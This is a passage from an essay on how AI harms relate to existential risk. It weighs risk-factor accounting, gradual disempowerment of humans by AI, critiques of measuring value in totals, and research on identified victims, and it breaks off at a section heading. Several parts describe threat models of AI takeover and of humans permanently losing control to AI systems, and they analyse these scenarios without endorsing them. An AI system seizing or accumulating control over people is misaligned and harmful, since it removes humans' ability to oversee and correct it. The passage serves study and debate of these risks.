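If there were no chance of war, the risk would be 1 per cent, so war contributes 0.4 percentage points, more than a quarter of the total. A treaty that halved the chance of war would be a security factor, since it would lower the total from 1.4 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Keeping AI agents out of nuclear command could lower the total by the same amount without preventing any war, if it cut the risk in wartime from 3 per cent to 2 per cent.

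The calculation assumes that war causes the whole difference between a 3 per cent and a 1 per cent risk. But distrust between governments might lead both to wars and to reckless races to build AI. If so, preventing the war would not stop the race, and the risk would stay above 1 per cent.

Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and estimates that around a tenth of it would disappear if he knew the great powers would stay at peace. By that estimate, war contributes more than a percentage point, which exceeds most of the individual dangers he examines. These figures are his own judgements. Nobody can compare a sample of civilisations that fought with a sample that didn't, as public health researchers compare smokers with non-smokers. A risk factor can also change while the weapons stay the same. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord wrote that the nuclear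 powers had come substantially closer to nuclear war than when he was writing the book. If such events raised the chance of war in the example from 20 per cent to 30 per cent, war's contribution would rise to 0.6 points.

### Paths from present harms to catastrophe

Describing AI harms as risk factors brings many more of them into discussions of existential risk, along with many more possible remedies. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) objected that researchers had concentrated on single events that could kill everyone directly. They prefer a formula from disaster studies, in which risk is hazard times vulnerability times exposure. In a pandemic, the hazard is the virus. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb, such as distrust of doctors. Exposure is how much the virus reaches vulnerable people, for example through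 crowded housing. A government that can't stop new viruses from appearing can still reduce distrust and crowding. Nobody has units for measuring any of the three at the scale of a civilisation, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. According to *What could go wrong?*, the United Nations' disaster office uses the same three terms in its 2023 report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*.

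One of Liu and colleagues' AI examples starts with surveillance. The tools that help police follow protesters, such as automated hacking, drones and satellite image analysis, can also help an army find a rival's hidden missiles. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may fire them early in a crisis, which could lead to a large nuclear war. There is good evidence that AI surveillance has spread to many kinds of state. The later steps rest on reasoning about deterrence that has never been fully tested. Scientists also disagree about how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the climate, and therefore about whether such a war could end humanity.

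Liu and colleagues also warn people who want a technical solution. Politicians may adopt a simple measure, such as a subsidy for AI safety research, as a symbolic gesture and neglect the institutions that would have to cope when something goes wrong.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's definition to AI that already exists or that companies are clearly about to deploy. One path it describes begins with the systems that choose what people see on social media. Companies design these systems to hold attention, because attention sells advertisements. Posts that make people angry hold attention well, and false claims spread with them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people came across conspiracy theories about vaccines this way. In a deadlier pandemic, so many people who believed such theories might refuse vaccines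 and quarantine that governments could no longer contain the disease.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite plenty of research on the early links in their argument, including work on polarisation, echo chambers and disinformation campaigns, but they give no source for their claims about vaccine conspiracy theories during the pandemic. It is harder to say how much vaccine refusal the systems caused, since some people already distrusted vaccines. There is no direct evidence for the last link. Several countries handled Covid-19 badly, but it came nowhere near ending civilisation, so the argument depends on a much worse disease.

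Ord's risk factors make some other disaster more likely, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that small harms can together be the disaster. Ord says he uses "catastrophe" in the usual sense of a single decisive event, as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls this the decisive view of AI risk and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which harms that people usually file under ethics or social policy build up until they pass a critical threshold.

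Her idea could work out as follows. Fake videos become so common that people stop believing real ones. AI-assisted fraud weakens the banks, and automated attacks shut down hospitals every few months. The country recovers each time, but with less money and less trust. Then an attack disables the electricity grid. People ignore official instructions because they assume the broadcasts are fake, the state can't pay for repairs, and order breaks down permanently. There is already evidence for the first steps, since fakes, fraud and cyberattacks all occur, and politicians can already dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. But nobody has found the point past which a society can't recover. History gives some reason to doubt that it is near, because societies have absorbed enormous shocks. The two world wars, for example, hardly show on a graph of world population.

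Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a hostile machine, a single technical leap or a final blow. This can start with lost jobs, as employers replace workers with cheaper AI. Governments come to draw most of their revenue from the firms that run the AI, and they need fewer people as taxpayers, officials or soldiers. Strikes then lose their force, and elections may matter less to those in charge. If people can never win the influence back, this could be an existential catastrophe, like the handover to AI agents described earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path with a harsher end, in which people without work can't afford what they need to survive.

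Economists can study the first link with data on jobs and wages. The nearest evidence for the political links comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers rely less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists still disagree about how much that weakens democracy. The claim that people could never recover their influence is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection.

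*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. also both assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. This seems more plausible in Kulveit et al.'s account, where the economy keeps running for someone's benefit. The kind of slow collapse Kasirzadeh describes might stop the technology driving it, because a country without reliable electricity will struggle to run data centres.

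These paths require different remedies from a sudden takeover. An engineer who fears that a machine will seize control wants to make it safe or not build it. If the danger comes through unemployment, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that much of the work would have to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That is work for labour ministries and welfare offices, most of which have never considered preventing existential catastrophe part of their job.

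### Can anything be a risk factor?

Almost any problem can be linked to the end of civilisation by some chain of events. Late trains, for example, could anger voters, who could then elect reckless leaders, who could start wars. If that is enough to make late trains an existential risk factor, the label doesn't help a government decide what to do first.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, gives a more formal version of the objection. Catastrophe is more probable given some condition exactly when the condition is more probable given catastrophe, so probabilities alone can't show which is the cause. For example, if panic buying tends to come before disasters, then disasters are more probable after panic buying, but banning it would not prevent any of them. The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. If a pandemic kills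 most of humanity and a war then kills the survivors, it is unclear which was the existential risk and which was the risk factor.

One participant replies that a cause is something a person could change to change the result, and that "factor" describes how a condition relates to someone's work. An official who works on disease treats a possible war as an outside factor, while a diplomat trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one. This answers the puzzle about pandemics and wars, and it also means that calling an AI harm a factor doesn't make it less dangerous than the risk it contributes to. But late trains could still count as risk factors under this definition.

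To separate serious risk factors from trivial ones, such as late trains, someone has to estimate how much the existential risk would fall if each harm disappeared. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that could end civilisation, and a 5 per cent chance that such a pandemic would end it if people broadly trusted their doctors. If misinformation from social media raises the 5 per cent to 6 per cent, it adds 2% × 1%, or one in 5,000, to the risk. That would be a large contribution compared with most things governments spend money on. If misinformation raises the 5 per cent only to 5.01 per cent, it adds one in 500,000. Late trains may add less than one in a trillion, so a government can safely ignore them as a danger to civilisation.

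Estimating how much a factor adds to a risk also shows when a claim depends on the unit chosen, such as a single model or a whole industry. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count AI's energy use as a factor in climate risk. They cite a 2019 estimate that training a single language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than one part in 100 million of the roughly 40 billion tonnes the world emits each year. They also cite an estimate that the whole technology industry caused 3 to 3.6 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. That share is large enough to matter for climate policy, though much of it had nothing to do with AI.

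An estimate of how much AI contributes to existential risk also has to count the ways AI lowers that risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of these, so their paper can't show whether today's AI makes a catastrophe more or less likely overall. Liu and colleagues note that surveillance that helps a dictator could also catch someone building a biological weapon. Ord accepts that some conditions raise the risk at one level and lower it at another.

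Sizing answers the objection in principle, but it works only where someone can reasonably estimate the middle links, and for most AI harms nobody can. In the pandemic example, the difference between one in 5,000 and one in 500,000 came entirely from a number about trust that I could have set anywhere. Ord warns that his estimates for whole categories of risk could easily be three times too high or too low, and the contribution of one harm within a category is even harder to judge. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare the AI effects in their diagram by counting how many dangers each one contributes to, and they call the results "speculative at best".

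A second difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Vose Software's *Testing and modeling causal relationships introduction*, a guide for risk analysts, explains that a factor's share of a risk comes from comparing the actual world with an imagined one without that factor, and that analysts may have to allow for interactions between factors. A country might, for example, collapse if it suffers any three of four pressures: mass unemployment, constant fraud, fake news and failing hospitals. If it suffers all four, removing any one would not prevent the collapse, so by this comparison each contributes nothing, even though removing any two would save the country. If harms accumulate in the way Kasirzadeh describes, an analyst who sizes them one at a time could dismiss every one of them and miss the collapse.

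The opposite error is also possible. If war is dangerous only because the armies have given their weapons to AI agents, preventing the war and taking back the weapons would each remove the same 0.4 points of risk. Advocates of each measure could claim the full reduction, but doing both would still remove only 0.4 points.

### Harms that contribute almost nothing

Suppose a bank's program refuses mortgages to thousands of people because of their race, even though they could afford them. Some spend decades renting worse housing, and their children go to worse schools. The program's effect on the probability of an existential catastrophe may well be zero. If so, a ranking by contribution to existential risk would place it below a program that makes people very slightly angrier about foreign policy, even if the bank refused ten times as many families.

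Something like this happens in the work of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who plainly care about present harms. Their diagram, which they don't claim is complete, contains seven kinds of causal link, from arms races to carbon emissions, but not discrimination. They also judge that AI's effect on relations between states and their own citizens, which they discuss mainly as surveillance, "seems to be of less concern" than its effect on relations between states. Surveillance contributes to only one of their six sources of catastrophe, a permanent repressive regime, while tension between states contributes to five. This is reasonable as a tentative judgement about existential risk. But by the same reasoning, the arrest of a woman whom a camera mistook for someone else ranks low because it is unlikely to lead to a worldwide dictatorship, however seriously it harmed her.

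Ord's advice on funding could have the same effect. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes his rule that, when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the ideal worldwide portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. The critique complains that Ord says too little about which risks are easier to reduce. But the rule would also leave the bank's victims with nothing if a funder applied it to everything AI does. It makes more sense for money already set aside for existential risk. Even there, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, suggests that priorities should also depend on other serious consequences.

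Treating a harm purely as a risk factor can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a bank refuses loans to minorities, and the government objects only because their anger could make the country unstable. It could reduce the instability by compensating the people who were refused or by banning their protests. If only stability counts, the ban may look better because it is cheaper. Anyone who thinks the bank wronged these people will see that the ban wrongs them again.

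Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen have a good reply to the general complaint. They write that present harms may magnify other existential risks "over and above" the damage they already do. For example, someone can oppose false medical advice because it is killing people now and also because it could make a future pandemic worse. The second reason doesn't cancel the first, and it may win the support of people who had never thought much about misinformation. Experiments can separately test whether members of the public in fact trade one concern for the other.

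The reply is logically sound, but it protects the bank's victims only if whoever sets the priorities keeps counting the first reason. A foundation that scores every grant by its effect on existential risk has stopped counting it, even if its staff care about discrimination. It could instead keep a separate budget for present harms, or score each grant on both present harms and existential risk. Campaigners against discrimination should also be careful about using the language of catastrophe to attract such a foundation's money. If a later estimate shows that biased mortgage decisions don't affect humanity's survival, the foundation will have no reason to keep funding their work, even though the bank may still be turning the same families away.

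## Does the language of totals and probabilities leave out particular human goods?

A separate budget for present harms would help the families the bank turned away. Some critics think it would not go far enough, because they object to scoring people's losses at all. A woman who fears that AI will kill her daughter values her daughter as herself, not as one eight-billionth of humanity. Particular human goods are the specific people, relationships, places, works and practices that people value in this way. These critics say that anyone who discusses AI in totals and probabilities leaves such goods out.

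The charge that totals and probabilities leave out particular human goods combines three claims. The first is that a common measure cannot express some kinds of value, so even a carefully calculated total will omit them. This claim is conceptual, and philosophers argue about it without data. The second is that people who work with a measure stop noticing what it omits, and the third is that institutions that adopt the measure stop funding what it omits. These two are predictions about behaviour and need evidence. The first claim could be true and the others false, since people can use a measure and still notice what it omits. For example, a doctor who records a patient's weight usually remembers that the patient also has a family.

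### What a total can't express

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something more valuable. Suppose a village could replace its old chapel with a finer one for free. A villager who cared only about how much beauty the village had would agree at once. Many villagers would hesitate, and Cohen thinks they would have a reason to.

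Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing the chapel that don't reduce to how much value it contains. A villager or a visitor may value it as the particular valuable thing it is. The villager may also value it for its special relation to her, such as her parents having married there. He adds more briefly that people should accept some things as given and not treat everything as material to improve.

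Anyone who must always choose the option with the most total value has to make the swap. They could try to avoid this by counting the loss of the old chapel, say as a penalty of fifty points for destroying something people already cherish. That answers part of the objection. But suppose vandals will burn down two similar chapels elsewhere unless the village demolishes its own. The penalty is now fifty points for demolishing and a hundred for refusing, so demolition gives the higher total. A villager attached to this chapel may still refuse. People who think in totals will call that favouritism, and Cohen's supporters can reply that being attached to something involves favouring it.

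Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three justifications for keeping the chapel. He finds problems with two, which he calls existential and attitudinal conservatism, and argues that a third, object-affecting conservatism, can solve these problems. This third view concerns what happens to the object itself. The old chapel would lose something if the village demolished it, but a finer chapel that nobody builds can't lose anything. The same contrast arose over the future people in Grant B's total.

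According to a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the bias is not absolute, so the villagers could still demolish the chapel if they needed the site for a hospital. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes, and partly disagrees with, a passage in which Cohen declines to say how far his conservative truth should prevail when it conflicts with other truths. A foundation could therefore accept everything Cohen argues and still not know whether to restore a chapel or fund AI safety.

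Elizabeth Anderson's objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) goes further than Cohen's. She argues that people value things in different ways, and not just to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers, admire great scientists and use spanners, and each attitude has its own standards for how to treat its object. A price suits a spanner, because the owner loses nothing important by exchanging it for an equally good one. A father who sold his daughter would show that he didn't love her, however high the price.

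Even if Anderson is right, people may still be able to choose sensibly between a daughter's safety and other goods. Trainor (2006), in *Realms of Value*, studied a dispute over the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument in southern Utah, where people described the land's value in quite different terms. An economist might ask what people would pay for it, while others spoke of obligations to nature or of their own cultural identity. Trainor distinguishes incommensurable things, which no single unit can accurately measure, from incomparable things, which people can't rank at all. Most parents can't put a number on a child's happiness, but they can decide whether a better job justifies moving her to a new school.

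Trainor suggests that people in such a dispute can discuss it without adopting a common measure, though she concedes that this has theoretical and practical difficulties. A parliament could debate an AI licensing law this way. A foundation with two thousand applications and six staff would find it much harder, which is one reason such foundations favor scores.

The philosopher Alice Crary rejects totals more completely. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she criticises longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a moral priority, and the effective altruism it grew from. She argues that both assume someone can measure well-being from a detached "point of view of the universe". Crary thinks this detachment hides relationships that determine what is right. For example, suppose two workers each receive $1,000, one as a gift and the other as repayment of wages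 her employer stole. The payments may affect their welfare equally, but only someone who knows the history can tell that the second was owed.

In an earlier essay, *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Crary concludes that it makes no sense to speak of doing the "most good". On this view, acting rightly means responding justly to the circumstances, which sometimes requires helping people and sometimes giving them what they are owed. If it is right to repay a worker, doing so doesn't make the world morally worse, even if the same money could have produced more welfare elsewhere.

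The stolen wages are a good reason not to judge an action by its effect on welfare alone, but a weaker reason to stop counting the people affected. Once someone understands what the employer did, it still matters whether he did it to three workers or three thousand. Crary herself appeals to the "huge numbers of people" who are already dying and losing their homes because of climate change. Her argument is stronger against a funder who never investigates the history than against one who investigates it before counting.

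### Survival as more than a sum of welfare

Philosophers who distrust totals can still care about extinction. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live full lives but that a collision will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their activities would seem less worthwhile. A scientist might stop looking for a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and a novelist might wonder whom she is writing for.

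On this account, people need later generations because so much of what they value is unfinished or meant for others. A calculation that adds up everyone's welfare could count the scientist's unhappiness as a loss, but she is unhappy because nobody will ever have the treatment, and a pill that cheered her up would not change that. Scheffler is predicting how most people would react to news of the collision, and research would have to test that prediction.

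Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has value as an end in itself, which gives us a reason to want it to continue apart from the welfare of additional people. Many people think about endangered animals this way. They want tigers to survive, but they don't think a world with twice as many tigers would be twice as good. Someone who agrees with Frick can care a great deal about human extinction without claiming that it would be a thousand times worse if it prevented 10 trillion future lives rather than 10 billion.

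Frick sees humanity as something like a particular good on a very large scale. On his view, contrary to what some critics think, people can worry about extinction without calculating with trillions of future lives. His view doesn't determine how much of this year's budget to spend on preventing extinction.

### When a measure takes over

Sociologists call expressing different things in a common measure, so that people can compare them, commensuration. Governments have long done it, and something is usually lost. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) retells the historian Theodore Porter's example of the hide, an old English unit of land equal to what an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the place could say how big it was. Distant officials could administer acres far more easily. But acres ignore fertility, so a king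 who gave every soldier ten acres would have left some rich and others hungry.

"Expected lives saved" is a standard unit, like the acre. Donors in London and San Francisco can apply it to a clinic in Malawi or a laboratory in Toronto without knowing much about either. Because it requires so little local knowledge, they also learn little from it about what the people there care about.

Nguyen worries mainly about people adopting such a measure as their own goal, which he calls value capture. Someone starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution then offers a simplified version, often a number, which comes to dominate the person's decisions without being adjusted to their situation. In one of his examples, a couple on a long European holiday with a relative of his would not go to the opera because sitting through it would leave them with fewer steps on their fitness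 trackers.

Better evidence comes from research on American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which Nguyen summarises. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank the schools, students often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby. Afterwards, most students tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had a sensible reason, since employers also looked at the rankings, but a majority seemed to care about the rankings themselves.

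Explaining a number's limits may not prevent this. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index published its ranking of countries with a long report explaining that the index grossly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up the ranking, although no money or other reward depended on it.

Nguyen's cases concern exercise, education and government, so they show only that value capture could happen to people who work on AI risk. He also does not count people as captured if they use a number as a stand-in for what they value and regularly check whether it still serves them. For example, a grant officer at a foundation who scores proposals by how much they lower the risk of extinction has not been captured if she stops every few months to ask what the scores have missed. But suppose she compares proposals only by their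 scores, while still saying that she wants people to have good lives. Nguyen calls this application capture, because her stated values have not changed but she now applies them only by using the number.

A researcher could test this fairly directly by giving grant officers the same proposals with and without a column for expected lives saved, including one that would close a much-loved village school, and seeing who mentions the school. She would also have to follow the officers for months, because Nguyen describes a habit that develops slowly. The result is hard to guess. People with fitness trackers get rewarding feedback many times a day, while a grant officer gets none from an estimate of extinction risk and might be less tempted to chase it. But a walker who overdoes it may eventually notice her sore knees, and the grant officer would have no similar warning.

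Nguyen thinks value capture can sometimes be justified. A single shared target can be worth having despite its drawbacks when very many people have to act together, as with vaccination or carbon emissions, but he thinks families and small communities should decide other matters for themselves. By that test, preventing AI from killing everyone looks like a suitable shared target, while the use of an AI tutor in a village school seems to be a matter for the village. A funder who scored the tutor by its effect on extinction risk would be applying the shared target to a local decision.

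### Does the money follow the measure?

An institution can change what it funds even if nobody in it changes their mind. Many law schools abandoned distinctive missions, such as supporting underserved communities, after a public ranking of law schools appeared. Nguyen explains that administrators may have valued those missions as much as ever, but a school that kept to them fell in the ranking and promptly lost donations and applicants. This is good evidence that funding can change this way in a field where one ranking influences nearly everyone's choices.

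Crary makes the same claim about animal charities in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. She writes that evaluators who follow effective altruism have elevated some organisations, partly defunded others and pressed still others to change their missions to suit the metrics. Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine organisations its top two ratings in 2019, eight of which worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two aimed to change the system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare improvements than in those of long-term efforts to change the system. Critics call this measurability bias, a preference for whatever is easiest to measure.

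The ratings show which charities the evaluator preferred, but not that the others lost money as a result, since new donors who follow the ratings may not have given anything before. Establishing a loss would require comparing donations to low-rated charities before and after the ratings began. Many effective altruists accept that some of their programmes have relied too much on what trials can measure, but reply that their principles don't prevent them from assessing social movements too, with help from history and political theory. Crary thinks this can't work, because people who judge from a detached viewpoint won't recognise the injustices that such movements fight. Her objection is again conceptual, and what these funders go on to support would be a better guide to whether she is right.

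People who calculate can also help protect something that nobody can price. The sociologist Wendy Espeland wrote a book about Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded most of a small Yavapai reservation. The Yavapai said their land was not for sale, but some officials thought they were bargaining for a higher price. In his review of the book, McCool quotes Espeland on the distortions that come from trying "to commensurate the incommensurable". But he also describes how the tribe stopped the dam together with a group of "number-crunching bureaucrats", including the officials who had misunderstood the Yavapai. The powerful federal agency behind the dam had treated it as an article of faith.

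### In defence of counting

A count of all 8 billion people includes the woman's daughter, the daughter's best friend and everyone else whom anybody loves. A donor can prefer saving 200 people to saving 8 without thinking that people are interchangeable, because she may believe that each of the additional 192 matters as much to someone as the daughter does to her mother. Love gives the mother a reason to save her own child first, but it would be a poor excuse for a health minister who saved only the people he knew. This reply is strongest for people now alive. It is much weaker for a total of 10 trillion future people, most of whom nobody has met or would miss if they never existed.

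People who refuse to compare goods still divide money between them. A government may decline to weigh an archive of a dying language against AI safety research because the two are too different, but its budget will still give each some amount. Without an open comparison, that amount may depend on last year's figure or on which group has contacts in the ministry. A written calculation, even a bad one, lets people see and dispute its assumptions.

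Counting can also direct attention to animals that people's attachments leave out. Animal Charity Evaluators reports that for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, people kill 3,400 farm animals, yet groups that help farm animals receive only a small fraction of donations to animal causes. Donors know and love dogs, but few have met a battery hen, and they may notice hens only through a number. The claim about attention is therefore incomplete unless it also covers what people overlook when they have no measure.

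Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, thinks people take extinction too lightly because it sounds abstract. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), he observed that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They seem to put extinction in a separate category, closer to fiction than to death. If he is right, people who talk about "extinction" may lose sight of particular people even before anyone calculates a total, and it could help to recall that the total includes about 2 billion children. This was only an observation, and experiments on statistics and compassion are a better test of how people respond to large numbers.

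Survival is also a precondition of every particular human good. If everyone dies, no one will speak any language, restore any chapel or love any daughter. This doesn't mean that survival should come first in every budget, as people sometimes conclude. A concert organiser, for example, spends her money on musicians even though the concert also can't happen without breathable air.

The size of a grant's effect on survival also matters. There are about 7,000 living languages. If extinction would end all of them, Grant B's one-in-a-billion reduction in risk saves 0.000007 languages in expectation. If the same $1 million would save one language for certain, someone who cared only about languages should spend it that way. The precondition argument becomes persuasive when the reduction in risk is larger, or when someone adds up everything else that survival makes possible, but adding those goods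 together again requires a common measure.

### One language and two futures

An imaginary valley of four hundred people who speak a language found nowhere else can show where the vocabularies differ. Six-year-old Mira is learning the language from her grandmother, along with the name of every field and well.

In one future, AI kills everyone on Earth, including Mira. In the other, AI kills no one, but humans permanently lose any say in how it runs the farms, the clinic and the school, as it does everywhere else, much like the gradual disempowerment described earlier. The systems treat people well enough, but they work best in a global language, and Mira's generation stops using its own. Sixty years later, Mira is the last speaker. When she dies at ninety, the systems have perfect recordings of the language and can speak it better than she could.

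| Vocabulary | AI kills everyone | Humans survive but lose their place |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of the species, Mira included | No loss |
| Expected value | 8 billion deaths and the loss of a long future | A loss or a gain, depending on how well people and machines live |
| Cost-effectiveness | $4 billion for the valley's 400 lives, at $10 million each | No loss, unless someone puts a price on the language |
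| Risk factor | The catastrophe itself | A loss only if it makes some other catastrophe more likely |
| Present harms | Little, until people are already dying | A school that has stopped teaching in the children's language |
| Security | The failure to stop a hostile system | No loss if the systems are not hostile |
| Normal technology | An outcome too unlikely to plan around | A change like the arrival of television, which schools can resist |
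| Particular goods | Mira, her grandmother, and everything they were doing | The end of a language that people spoke to each other |

In the first future, leaving the language out of the total hardly matters. Speakers who accept that the danger is real all have reason to prevent it, and if they succeed, the language survives along with Mira. In the second future, several of them would count no loss. Someone who uses the broader term existential risk might call this future a catastrophe because humans can never regain control, but they would say the same if every valley had kept its language. The objection that totals leave out particular goods therefore matters more for displacement than for extinction.

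An economist could try to fill the gap by asking the 400 speakers what they would pay to keep their language. If they offered $500 each, the economist would value the language at $200,000. That figure is better than none, but it depends partly on the speakers' income. If everyone in the valley became twice as rich, they might offer $1,000 each, though the language would mean no more to them than before. Some might refuse to answer, as the Yavapai refused to name a price for their land.

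Describing what matters in terms of particular goods doesn't settle conflicts between them. Languages also died out long before AI, often because parents wanted their children to get work in a bigger one. Mira may prefer the global language, in which she can talk to millions of people, while her grandmother would give almost anything to hear her own language in the playground. Both are attached to something particular, so we would still have to decide whose attachment should prevail, and whether a machine that speaks the grandmother's language to nobody has preserved it.

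### Would a total favour humans?

If AI killed everyone, machines might remain, perhaps in large numbers, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody behind. Suppose humanity's future would otherwise contain 10 trillion people. If AI killed the 8 billion people now alive, and 10 trillion equally happy machines existed in place of their descendants, total welfare, with everyone's counted equally, would fall by less than 0.1 per cent. If the machines were slightly happier than the humans would have been, the total would rise. Someone who cares only about the total should not much mind the first outcome and should welcome the second.

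One could resist this conclusion by denying that the machines would be happy. They may not be conscious, in which case nothing would be good or bad for them, or they may suffer. They may also pursue goals that make no one's life go well. But the opposite is also possible, so someone who worries about extinction for impartial reasons needs an argument that machine lives would probably contain less value than human lives. The fact that the machines would not be human isn't enough, because an impartial total gives no extra weight to any species.

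Others reply that people can only judge the future by their own values. Human children will share most of those values and machines probably won't, so a future under machines would look worse to us. It is hard to say how much worse. Companies train AI on human writing, so its values might be closer to ours than an alien's would be, and our descendants in a thousand years may well disagree with us about almost everything.

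Counting only people alive today doesn't guarantee caution either. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. In expectation, that would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. But more than 60 million people die every year, or over 600 million in ten years. If AI would have prevented more than about one in eight of those deaths, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows whether AI could do that, and it would have to prevent a larger share if the pause removed more of the risk. Someone who would support the pause even if it meant more deaths among people alive today must value something besides the number of present lives saved.

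Cohen's bias would explain this, because it gives people a reason to keep humanity even if they could replace it with something better, much as the villagers have a reason to keep their chapel. Frick's view gives a similar reason, while Scheffler's depends more on what the machines would do. They might play our music or finish our proofs, and so continue some of what we value, but they would have no use for a cancer treatment.

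People may also be less attached to humanity as a whole than they think. Suppose everyone alive could either live to 120 in good health, with no more children ever, or die next year in a plague, after which frozen embryos would restore the species. Many would probably choose the long lives, even though humanity would then end. That would suggest they care more about the people they know than about the species, but not that they care nothing for it, because the alternative is so terrible for them and everyone they love.

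If the wish to preserve humans rests on attachments like these, people who reject particular goods as bias lose one of their best reasons to prefer human survival to capable and happy successors. A campaigner who counts trillions of future lives, but would be horrified if machines lived all of them, is relying on a reason that her calculation leaves out.

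## How do people respond to large numbers, single victims and frightening messages?

Yudkowsky suspected that people who hear about human extinction stop thinking about anyone in particular. Psychologists have studied similar reactions for decades, mostly with charity appeals, health warnings and messages about climate change. AI campaigners have taken advice from this research to tell one person's story, use few statistics, and give an audience something to do if they frighten it. Some of the advice rests on experiments that later researchers failed to replicate. Most of it also concerns dangers that people have seen before, so even well-supported findings may not apply to an AI catastrophe.

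### One girl or three million children

Much of the advice about stories goes back to a few small experiments on a university campus in Pennsylvania, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). In one, 159 people earned $5 each by filling in a survey about technology, then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Another group read statistics, for example that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. The rest read both. On average, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after the statistics, and $1.43 after both. Adding the statistics seems to have cancelled most of the effect of Rokia's story.

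In another experiment, with 121 people, half first read a short explanation that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The explanation made giving more consistent by lowering the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics stayed near $1.20.

Small and colleagues think that a particular child arouses sympathy, which careful thought then weakens, whereas statistics arouse little sympathy in the first place. To test this, they had some people do arithmetic before reading the letter and others write down their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than the others did, but no less in response to the statistics. People may also respond to proportions, since two dollars might solve a noticeable part of one girl's problem but only a negligible part of three million children's.

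A name and a photograph also give donors information about the victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003) had earlier tried to isolate the effect of identification in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They asked people to donate toward a house for a poor family, telling some that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would select one later. Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when the charity had already chosen.

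Later researchers have mostly found little or no identified-victim effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect appeared mainly in appeals that resembled Rokia's, with a photograph of one poor child. One of the largest experiments in the pool had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When other researchers corrected the pooled correlation for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to 0.002.

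Those researchers also tried to replicate the Rokia study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving (at most 0.3 per cent, allowing for error), compared with 6 or 7 per cent in the original experiments. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed in field experiments.

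So an AI campaigner has little reason to fear that a statistic will weaken a good story, or to expect that naming a victim will bring in more support by itself. Extinction also fits the original theory awkwardly. Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so a campaigner would have to invent the victim. But the victims of a real takeover would include everyone the listener knows, so the listener could name many of them.

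The idea that people respond to proportions doesn't give a clear prediction for AI either. Extinction would kill 8 billion people out of 8 billion, the largest possible proportion. But the earlier Grant B saves 8 expected lives out of 8 billion for $1 million, which sounds tiny. If proportions matter, the same risk could seem enormous when a speaker describes the danger and trivial when she explains what a donation would achieve.

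### Does compassion fade as the numbers grow?

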